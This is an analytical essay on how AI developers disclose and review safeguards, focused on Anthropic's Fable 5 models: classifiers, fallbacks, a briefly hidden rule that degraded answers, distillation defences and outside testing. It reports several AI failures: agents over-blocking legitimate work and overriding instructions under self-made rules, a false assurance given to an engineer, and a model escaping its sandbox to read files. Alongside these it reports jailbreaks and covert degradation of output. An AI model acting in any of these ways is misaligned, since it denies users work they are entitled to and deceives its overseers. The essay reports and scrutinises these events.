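# Should disclosure and review standards for AI safeguards depend on the harm they target?

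## What do AI safeguards protect, and what can be disclosed about them?

An AI safeguard is any measure a developer takes to block, limit or monitor some uses of its model. Most of these models are large language models, programs that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Most people encounter safeguards as refusals, such as when a chatbot declines to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Developers also run many safeguards that users seldom notice, and some of these have little to do with protecting the public.

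A misuse safeguard is meant to stop users from harming third parties, for example through a biological or cyber attack. A commercial safeguard protects the developer's business, for example against copying or competition. A safeguard is mixed-purpose if the developer has both public-safety and business reasons for it.

Misuse safeguards are better documented. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve developers promise measures to keep unauthorised users from accessing a model's dangerous capabilities. The threats they most often name are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Eleven also promise to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. METR's list of threats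 does not include copying a model by collecting its answers.

A single model can have several kinds of safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, which only vetted partners may use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the models' tests, risks and safeguards at release, Fable 5 has new safeguards for four subjects: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, copying, and building other leading AI models. Anthropic upgraded both models in September and kept one public and the other restricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

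### How safeguards work

The simplest method is to train the model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. But users keep finding jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get a model to do what its developer meant to prevent.

Developers therefore add classifiers, which are programs separate from the main model that check requests or answers and flag those in a restricted category. Fable 5's cyber classifier works in two stages. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A second language model then checks anything the probe flags, and the system combines both outputs to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the system on harmful exchanges it collected, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks generated by automated testers. For the biology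 classifier, Anthropic builds the training data from a written set of rules about what to allow and what to flag.

Any classifier will miss some harmful requests and wrongly flag some harmless ones (false positives). A developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless, so that ambiguous ones are unlikely to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

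The system can refuse a flagged request or use a fallback, passing the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to a model from its Opus line and show the user a message saying so. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a block by default, with a stated category, and can opt in to the fallback. A system can also keep the same model and make its answer worse without telling the user. Anthropic first planned to do this with requests for help building rival models, according to system card wording quoted by Willison (2026). The listed methods were altering the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, and attaching a small retrained component. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days of a public outcry.

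Other safeguards act on accounts. Anthropic's security researchers analysed 832 accounts, a subset of the company's bans, that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for some types of account, but it runs programmes that let verified security or life-science professionals bypass restrictions that apply to everyone else.

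Hidden reasoning is a less obvious case. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a developer may withhold the full text because it would be excellent training material for a competitor. LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out in a commentary on trade secrets that anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs, whereas full reasoning chains are not public.

### Four safeguards and the people they affect

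If the biology classifier fails, the potential victims of a biological weapon are at risk. They may number in the millions and have no relationship with the developer. Anthropic judged that risk serious enough to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which affected patients trying to understand a lab result, students, clinicians and researchers. The company narrowed the classifier in August, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model in Anthropic's own testing. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional drug developers remain largely shut out. Legitimate requests in these fields can be hard to distinguish from dangerous ones, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

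The cyber classifier is similar. Its failures would hurt the owners and users of whatever an attacker breaks into, from a company's database to a power grid. When it blocks too much, it hurts defenders. Anthropic concedes in its published account of what the classifier covers that it blocks some of the daily work of security professionals, including penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission). The day after launch, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quoted one researcher as saying that the model would refuse even to read a blog post. That is an anecdote, but it fits Anthropic's description of a deliberately wide margin. Blocking too much can also hurt third parties, because someone else can exploit a flaw that a defender fails to find.

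A defence against distillation has a different beneficiary. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum calls them in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Companies routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions, but they object when a rival distills those models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

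If the defence against distillation fails, the developer loses first, because a competitor gets what the developer paid to build in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic argues that the public loses too, because copied models are unlikely to keep the original's protections against misuse. This prediction about rivals' behaviour is plausible, but Anthropic's post includes no tests of copied models to support it. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, called distillation "the odd one out" among the categories that Fable 5's classifiers flag.

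It is harder to say who is harmed when a distillation defence flags legitimate use. Anthropic's example of a distiller's prompt reads like an ordinary request for data analysis. A campaign can be recognised by tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The customers most at risk of being flagged by mistake therefore seem to be those who send large batches of similar prompts for legitimate reasons, such as researchers running evaluations. Students, security researchers and startups also bear some of the burden, because Anthropic tightened verification for their accounts.

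A frontier-development restriction limits a model's help with building other leading language models. Anthropic's restriction covers work such as pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a new model's first and largest stage of training), the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. The company says it worries that Claude could speed up developers whose systems are as risky as its own and less well protected, but that it remains uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models. If the restriction fails, Anthropic loses ground to a rival whether or not its safety argument is right, and if the argument is right, everyone else also bears some risk. This is the clearest mixed-purpose safeguard of the four, and such cases are hard to classify. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5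 and Mythos 5* (2026), allows that the motive may be "a little from column A, a little from column B" but still considers it legitimate.

A frontier-development restriction that is too broad would affect academics and small companies who do machine-learning research and compete with nobody. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected to the restriction even when it stops the rivals it targets, and asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write competing applications. Nobody defends the interests of a would-be poisoner stopped by a biology classifier, but a restriction that correctly stops a rival may have stopped a lawful business whose customers would have gained from the competition.

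### What a developer can disclose, and to whom

"Being transparent about a safeguard" can mean at least five things. The cyber classifier illustrates each.

- That the safeguard exists. Anthropic announced the classifier in its launch post.
- What it covers. Anthropic later published a list that runs from ransomware, which it always means to block, to debugging and log analysis, which it means to allow.
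- That it acted on a given request. A message telling the user so is a trigger notice.
- How well it performs. On a test that asks a model to exploit flaws in the software engine behind the Chrome browser, the classifier flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.
- How it works inside. Anthropic describes the probe and the second model in outline, which is a long way from handing over the training examples or the exact threshold at which the classifier blocks.

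A developer can disclose any of these without the others. For example, the system card publicly disclosed that the original version of Fable 5's frontier-development restriction existed and roughly what it covered, but a user whose request triggered the restriction would not have been told.

A fair account of a safeguard's performance needs to give, for each subject, the share of harmless requests flagged and the share of harmful ones missed. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That figure doesn't separate correct flags from mistaken ones, and it averages over all users, including the many who never raise a restricted subject. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Suppose, to take an invented number, that 2% of sessions concern biology and the classifier blocks all of them. Biology then adds only 2 percentage points to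 the overall fallback rate, but the model is useless to biologists.

Who gets the information also matters. The affected user, whose request set off the safeguard, mostly needs the trigger notice. If the safeguard switches to a weaker model, the answer looks much like any other, so a user who doesn't know about the switch may blame their own code or misjudge what the better model can do.

The public is a much larger audience. It includes academics, journalists, voters and customers choosing between products, but also attackers and competitors, and anything a developer publishes is available to all of them.

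Vetted outside testers see more, under conditions that the developer sets. Their work is one form of external review, which means any testing or audit of a safeguard by a body outside the developer, whether or not the results are published. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the cyber classifier. In over 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, which is a jailbreak that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window. The institute is both a government body and a tester, so the audiences overlap somewhat.

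Disclosure to government is different because government can act on what it learns. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing that Amazon researchers had found a way around the cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the classifiers from before and after the fix, and Anthropic has since promised designated agencies early access to new models and their safeguards.

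A company can share information with one audience and withhold it from another. Anthropic's public post on distillation names only the general signs of a campaign, such as huge volume and repetitive prompts, but the company shares technical indicators privately with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities.

### The question

Disclosure and review standards for a safeguard cover which of the five kinds of information the developer owes to which of the four audiences, and who outside the company should check the safeguard. The question is whether these requirements should depend on the harm the safeguard targets. A biology classifier and a distillation defence might deserve different treatment because one prevents deaths and the other protects revenue. They might also deserve it for reasons that only tend to accompany the type of harm: how much an attacker would learn from disclosure,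 how badly a mistaken flag hurts the user, or how much the developer gains by drawing the boundary too wide. If those reasons fully explain why the treatment should differ, a rule could refer to them directly and leave out the type of harm.

"Stricter" is also ambiguous. It can mean more public disclosure or more thorough confidential review, and a safeguard may need much more of one than the other. Publishing the inner workings of a biology classifier could help someone plan a way around it, but a failure could do so much harm that there is a strong case for letting outside testers and government examine those workings closely. A frontier-development restriction may need more public disclosure and less confidential review. A machine-learning researcher whom it flags by mistake needs a trigger notice and a public statement of what it covers, which a confidential audit would not provide.

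## What happened when Claude Fable 5 hid one safeguard and announced the others?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it told users whenever one of three new safeguards acted, but not when a fourth did. Requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and users saw a message about the switch. Fable 5 itself answered requests flagged under the fourth safeguard, the frontier-development restriction, but its answers were deliberately weakened and users saw no message.

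Anthropic has since removed the original wording from its system card, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied the passage onto his blog the day after launch. Anthropic wrote there that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and listed prompt changes, steering vectors and the fine-tuning of a small added component as the methods. It gave no figure in the passage for how much worse the answers would be.

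In the card's chapter on model welfare (whether the model might have interests of its own), Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The company tracked those signs during development and found no increase in the version it launched.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Like the overall fallback rate, the 0.03% figure is an average over all customers. If all the affected traffic came from exactly 0.1% of organisations, and each sent as much as the average customer, the restriction would have weakened 30% of their requests. Companies that train language models probably use Claude far more than the average customer, which would lower that share, but they still had much more reason to worry than the 0.03% figure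 suggests. The figure was also a forecast, and Anthropic didn't break it down into rivals and bystanders. When the company rewrote the passage two days later, it removed the estimate and did not replace it.

### Where Anthropic disclosed the restriction

Anthropic disclosed the restriction's existence and described it in a 319-page system card that came out with the model. Readers found the passage quickly. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quoted it within an hour of someone posting the card there.

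The launch post, which ordinary customers were more likely to read, left out the frontier-development restriction. Anthropic promised there to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", then covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation.

This omission made another statement in the post misleading. Anthropic wrote that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. Customers would naturally conclude that no message meant full performance, but a session weakened by the hidden restriction would also have shown no fallback and no message. People working near the boundary could therefore no longer infer anything from the absence of a notice, even if the restriction never affected them. A student who got a bad answer while training a small language model could not tell whether a safeguard or an ordinary mistake by Claude had caused it.

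Some later press accounts get this wrong. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) calls the June safeguards "undisclosed", but Anthropic disclosed them in the system card, though not in the launch post. *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?*, from the French technology site Clubic, describes a technical problem that Anthropic fixed within two days, but the company had chosen the design and given reasons for it.

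The hidden safeguard is separate from the defence against distillation, though both are aimed at rivals. The distillation classifier was visible from the first day. Anthropic therefore gave notice of one safeguard against competitors but not of another, so the split between visible and hidden safeguards did not match the split between misuse and commercial ones.

### The objections and the reversal

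Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours of the release. The common complaint, she writes, was that the model broke users' expectation that a tool will either do what they ask or tell them it won't. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly released models, called it "appalling" to be underhandedly denied access to leading models for his work. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies".

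Will Brown, research lead at the startup Prime Intellect, raised two practical problems in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Without a notice, developers would not know that Anthropic thought they were breaking its rules, so they could not change what they were doing or dispute the judgement. The restriction could also have distorted the results of outside firms that test models for safety and reliability. A firm measuring how well Fable 5 builds training systems might have recorded the weakened score as the model's real ability, and anyone relying on the test would have underestimated the model. This seems to me the most serious objection, because it doesn't depend on any view of Anthropic's motives or of who should be allowed to build AI.

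Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would find Claude becoming "a bit dumb". That goes beyond the restriction Anthropic described, which covered building large language models and the systems and chips for training them. But users couldn't check from their own sessions whether the restriction stayed within those limits.

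Other critics objected to the restriction itself, so notifying users when it triggered would not have answered them. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science policy, said the policy made suspicions of monopoly more credible.

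By 10 June, Anthropic had agreed to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman, and WIRED received nearly the same statement. In a fuller announcement to developers, which Willison reprinted, the company said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cyber and biology. Anthropic explained that it had hidden the safeguard to launch quickly, because users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes longer.

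Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Fortune (2026) reported on 11 June that the company still insisted its limits did not affect "the vast majority of coding and ML work". Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. The spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers, so researchers near the boundary might be flagged more often, though they could now expect to be told when it happened.

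The decision to reverse took about two days, as accounts usually say. The rollout was announced to developers as "starting this week", so the hidden version may have stayed in place for some requests a little longer. Users had hardly any time with the visible version before Anthropic suspended the whole model on 12 June under the US export controls.

On 11 June Anthropic also amended the system card and listed the edits in a changelog. It rewrote the section on new safeguards, which now describes the restriction, like the other three, as a classifier that triggers a fallback. It deleted a footnote on the alignment (how well behaviour matches what the developer intends) of models with the earlier safeguard. It removed the word "further" from the same part of the card to make clear that the restriction no longer differed in kind from the other safeguards. It kept the discussion of model welfare,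 under a heading that refers to "competitive use safeguards", and marked it as applying to the first version.

That is a better record than most companies leave when they change a document, but it has a gap. Anthropic noted that it had replaced the description but did not reproduce the old text, so readers who want the original have to rely on people who copied it. The changelog also does not separately list one change of wording. Anthropic first wrote that the interventions would not affect the vast majority of coding work, then amended this to say that the classifiers "should not" affect the vast majority of AI development or research. The new assurance is more relevant to the people likely to be flagged, but also more tentative.

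The visible restriction was still in place in November. *Claude als Saboteur?*, an article by Cornelißen (2026) for a German trade site, reports that a software developer who triggers it receives a refusal labelled "frontier_llm", and that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it.

### Fable 5.2 and the claims of sabotage

With a later pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic instead used training to hold back the abilities that could most directly speed up AI development. Cornelißen's summary of the launch announcement gives two examples, improving the architecture of language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on AI chips. In these areas both models perform at about the level of Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic's less powerful line. Anthropic says that the limit does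 not extend to classic machine-learning research, programming by AI agents or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. It also says that it does not alter the limited abilities while the models are running. For a small set of topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, the models also visibly fall back to Opus 5.

This time Anthropic put the limit in the launch announcement. Evidence from outside the announcement also suggests that the limit is real. In his review of the models' system card, Mowshowitz notes that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research and development than the one Anthropic released. He thinks Anthropic may have weakened the model on purpose to stay under a threshold in its own safety policy, which applies when AI doubles the pace of the company's research progress. Anthropic's central estimate was 1.88 times. But Mowshowitz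 also reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met the day after the release, based on what it expected from future models, so weakening the model for that purpose would have gained it very little.

On 24 November a post on X accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging machine-learning projects, and by 27 November several developers had joined in. Astropulse, who makes image models for pixel art, compared the output of two models. The one Claude had helped build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who also has a contract with Anthropic, claimed that Claude tries to undermine AI research at every stage. He wrote a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his work away from Claude.

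Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied on X that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He wrote that Claude makes mistakes and that other AI agents can find them. He called the hidden safeguard of June an error and said that some of the criticism relied on screenshots of the outdated system card. He also confirmed the training limit in Fable 5.2. He thought many of the complaints reflected "overcaution", in which Claude too strictly follows rules it made up during a long task. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, he added that Anthropic sees the same behavior in its internal work and in Opus 5.5, which did not have the training changes.

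It is well documented that Anthropic weakened answers without notice in June and limited Fable 5.2 in training. Some also allege that Claude sabotages projects on purpose, but Cornelißen found no independent investigation that others could follow, only individual reports, some of which relied on a competitor's model as the judge.

Astropulse's comparison is striking but weak evidence. The amount of work in a training step depends on how many examples it includes, and two projects can differ in many other ways. An image generator for pixel art also lies outside the areas that Anthropic says it limited. The limit may still affect neighbouring work, and Cornelißen points out that Anthropic can't rule this out. But testing for that effect would take repeated runs on the same task, and Astropulse showed only one project from each assistant.

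The most detailed case comes from Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) relies on logs that Kozloski's engineer collected and Neon summarised. In October, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude to keep every preference members had stated about looks unless it hurt accuracy. Claude agreed, but an hour later one of its helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another soon added skin tone. Claude later told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay, but an agent deleted them within hours. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences.

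If the logs are accurate and complete, this is bad behaviour, and the false assurance to the engineer is worse than the deletion. The behaviour fits Arbus's description of a self-made rule that hardens over a long task, although overcaution doesn't explain telling the engineer something untrue. It is poor evidence for a hidden policy against rivals, because the code change names Opus 5.5 as co-author, and by Arbus's account that model has none of the research limits. Matchmaking also has nothing to do with building language models.

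### Why a confession proves little

Some of the accusers cited Claude's own admissions as evidence. Schirano said that when he challenged Claude, it admitted a mistake but gave no further explanation. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, replied that questioning a model about its behaviour proves nothing, because chatbots almost always apologise, even when they made the right choice.

An admission from Claude is weak evidence of its motives, and a denial would have been equally weak, because a language model has no dependable record of its motives to look up. It generates a likely continuation of the conversation, so an accusation influences the reply. Developers also train chatbots to be agreeable, which makes them more likely to apologize to an angry customer.

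Asking another company's model has a similar weakness. Kozloski said he told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which encourages the model to mistake ordinary bugs for sabotage. Keeper's logs are better evidence than Neon's assessment of them because the logs record what the agents did at the time.

A fairer test would give Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same kernel-optimisation task many times, with graders who don't know which model produced which answer. If Anthropic's description is right, the two should do about equally well. If Fable 5.2 did clearly worse, or hid its errors more often, the claim of sabotage would deserve serious attention. The same comparison on ordinary machine-learning work would show whether the limit applies more broadly than Anthropic says.

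Until someone runs such a test, much depends on how far people trust Anthropic's word that it changes nothing while the model is running. The events of June give them a reason for doubt, since the company has made such changes before and customers cannot see whether it is doing so again. But the public learned of the hidden safeguard because Anthropic had written it down on launch day, which is a reason for trust. I'd give that more weight. Breunig, however, who dismissed the confessions, also thinks Anthropic has lost the trust of people working at the leading edge of AI, and he cites the openly announced limits on Fable 5.2 as a reason.

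### Does a limit set in training need a trigger notice?

The limit on Fable 5.2 is a safeguard, since Anthropic adopted it to restrict what people can do with the model. But a trigger notice suits it poorly, because a notice concerns a particular request. In June the system did act on particular requests, classifying them as frontier development and weakening the answers. If Anthropic's description of Fable 5.2 is right, training left the model worse at kernel optimisation than it could have been for every user, so no particular request triggers the limit. To send notices, Anthropic would have to add a classifier that detects the subject, and that classifier would produce false positives.

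It would be a mistake to exempt every limit that comes from training. Developers also train models to refuse, but then the user learns of the limit from the refusal itself. Fine-tuning, one of the methods listed in June, is a form of training. A developer could also train a model to recognise a rival's request and answer it badly, without a separate program, and the user would be in the same position as Fable 5's users in June. A user should therefore get a notice if the model, as released, could do the job better than it is doing it for them, regardless of when the developer made the change. If the ability is missing for everyone, a clear public statement gives users most of what they need.

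A deliberate limit is different from the gaps that every model has because of its developer's training choices. Nobody expects a list of those gaps, but the developer knows roughly where a deliberate limit lies, while customers assume that a newer and more expensive model is better at everything. Cornelißen concludes that paying extra for Fable 5.2 makes no sense for kernel work. Customers can reach that conclusion only because Anthropic named the affected areas and gave a level of performance to compare against. The boundary is still unclear, because improving a language model's architecture overlaps with the ordinary research that Anthropic says it did not limit.

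A public statement also doesn't prove that the ability is missing. From the outside, a model that never learned a skill looks the same as one that learned not to show it, and the argument for omitting a notice applies only to the first. Telling them apart requires access that customers don't have, such as to the model's weights or to versions from before and after Anthropic applied the limit.

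## How are safeguards against biological and cyber misuse disclosed and reviewed today?

Developers give some outside testers access that customers don't have, including access to versions of a model with its safeguards removed. They do this mainly to find out how much harm the model could do in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and the results help them decide which safeguards it needs.

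### Capability thresholds

Until 2025, the leading developers defended their releases by saying that their models could not give dangerous help with biology. That changed within about three months, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all announced that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Their case for releasing the models now depended on classifiers that block dangerous answers and security that protects the weights from theft. Outsiders therefore need to know how good these safeguards are to judge whether such a model is safe.

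Developers tie these safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra protection. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

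In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic (2026) treats the underlying model as having reached the CB-1 threshold, which requires real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempt from them, a bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws) and protection for the model's weights. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It chose to go beyond the threshold's requirements by adding a broader biology classifier to Fable 5, because it thought the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

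METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has a similar threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. A developer that adopted the template would have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to those abilities. METR warns that the measures it lists may not be enough.

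### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes more about what its cyber classifier covers than about its biology classifier. In its list for Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as sabotaging a water system, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic blocks this work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
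- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as part of its safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, should get through, and any block is probably a mistake.

Anthropic split the work of finding software flaws between these groups. It aimed to block Fable 5 from finding flaws only when other widely available models could not find them. That boundary moves whenever competitors improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same. Anthropic has since loosened the policy. It allowed Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code in July and allowed Fable 5.1 to do the same in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Fable 5.1 still may not develop exploits. Outsiders could see what had changed because Anthropic had published the original list.

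For biology, Anthropic names the broad fields that remain blocked. It revised the classifier's written rules in August with advice from internal and external experts, but did not include the rules in its announcement or explain why it left them out. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and a detailed list of permitted topics could help them do it. But the same argument applies to the cyber list, which Anthropic published.

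Trigger notices work the same way for both classifiers, but the overall effect can still be hard to see. When Fable 5 returned in July after the export controls, many users thought it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) credits an outside benchmarking firm with showing within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

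Anthropic's performance figures are less complete. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the company's claim that Fable 5's revised cyber classifier blocks the technique behind the export controls in over 99% of cases. That is reassuring about this technique but is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks others. For the August biology update, Anthropic gave a figure for the fall in fallbacks but none for how often the new classifier catches harmful requests, saying only that it still "generally" triggers on them.

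OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to compare with Anthropic on current evidence. According to the 2025 AI Lab Watch post, OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their biology safeguards and decent evidence that they were robust, but not a complete argument that the models were safe. Google DeepMind also used classifiers, but its report did not state that they blocked harmful answers or how well they did so. This comparison is more than a year old and covers only biology.

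OpenAI's description of its special-access programme for life scientists also partly reveals what its safeguards cover. The programme gives approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks answers associated with weapons. Ordinary users can infer that OpenAI deliberately makes some of their answers less detailed.

### What outside testers see

Anthropic runs most of its tests itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 went through internal red-teaming, in which staff play the attacker, and then adversarial testing by outsiders. The most detailed public account of outside work on the model's biological risks is about Mythos 5, its less restricted version.

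Outside biology experts generally used an early "helpful-only" version of the model, with its harmlessness safeguards removed, and had web search and research tools. A panel from the consultancy Deloitte found the model more capable than its predecessor, with more realistic plans and better criticism of its own work. The outside experts also noticed that it often identified scientific flaws in a request but went ahead anyway.

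In a separate exercise with Frontier Design, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus using the final Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed every specialist pair. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools.

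Six pairs is a small sample, but Anthropic considered this result the strongest single sign that the model might be approaching CB-2. A trial in which five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios was less alarming, since every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic published the set-up and main results of these exercises in the system card. Readers get the Deloitte panel's conclusions through Anthropic's summary, so they cannot tell what the summary left out. The experts also worked without the safeguards, so their results do not show how well the biology classifier works, though they help explain why it is needed.

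The outside attacks on the cyber classifier, by contrast, tested the safeguard itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) describes them as an external bug bounty. The testers found no universal jailbreak. That was a good result, but customers could learn less from it than they might have assumed, because the jailbreak that led to the export controls was reportedly narrow.

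The UK AI Security Institute's access to Anthropic's models has varied. The institute tested Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 before its September release. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident during testing, though eWeek could not establish why Anthropic treated this model differently from Mythos 5.

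Another outside partner did test Mythos 5.1 and saw it exploit a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and reported it "for transparency". The UK institute was again one of the testers for Mythos 5.2 in November.

Developers have therefore decided, model by model, whether to give a government body access. The METR template would replace much of that discretion with a standing commitment. Independent evaluators would get access to the most capable versions of a model, including versions with minimal safeguards, and to its reasoning, unless the developer could show that the model was similar to or safer than one already assessed.

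### The cost to legitimate users

Complaints about Fable 5 began at launch. In Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities*, Joseph Delong, who runs the payments company Colossus Pay, said the model refused outright to audit a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. A biologist said Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 before she could even greet it.

Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 shows how much safeguards impair legitimate work better than such anecdotes do, because the two models have identical weights. On Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks in a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published both scores in the same table, with a footnote attributing the gap to cyber safeguards. According to paddo, the tasks had no cyber content, so the safeguards appear to have hindered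 ordinary programming rather than hacking.

The fallback model, which takes over after a safeguard triggers, can also introduce a weakness. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests occurred on this model. Reviewers therefore need to test the whole system, including the fallback.

Anthropic has been blocking fewer requests. It reported 60% fewer cyber false positives with Fable 5.1, but some of that reduction came from its decision to allow searches for software flaws rather than from a more accurate classifier.

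Blocks fell further with Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's early testing across three products, there were about 55% fewer than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories accounted for all blocks, cyber would have made up roughly three-quarters of them under Fable 5.1. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded and other classifiers also block requests.

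These are real improvements for users, but they do not show how often Fable 5.2 blocks legitimate work. A percentage fall in blocks does not reveal the starting rate and, like the fallback figure at launch, counts mistaken and correct blocks together. Biology blocks would also fall if frustrated biologists stopped sending requests, even if the classifier had not changed. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

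### Vetted access, data retention and appeals

Developers can reduce these drawbacks by lifting safeguards for people they have checked. Anthropic began doing this for cybersecurity before biology. Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software, had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries by June. Other organisations can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

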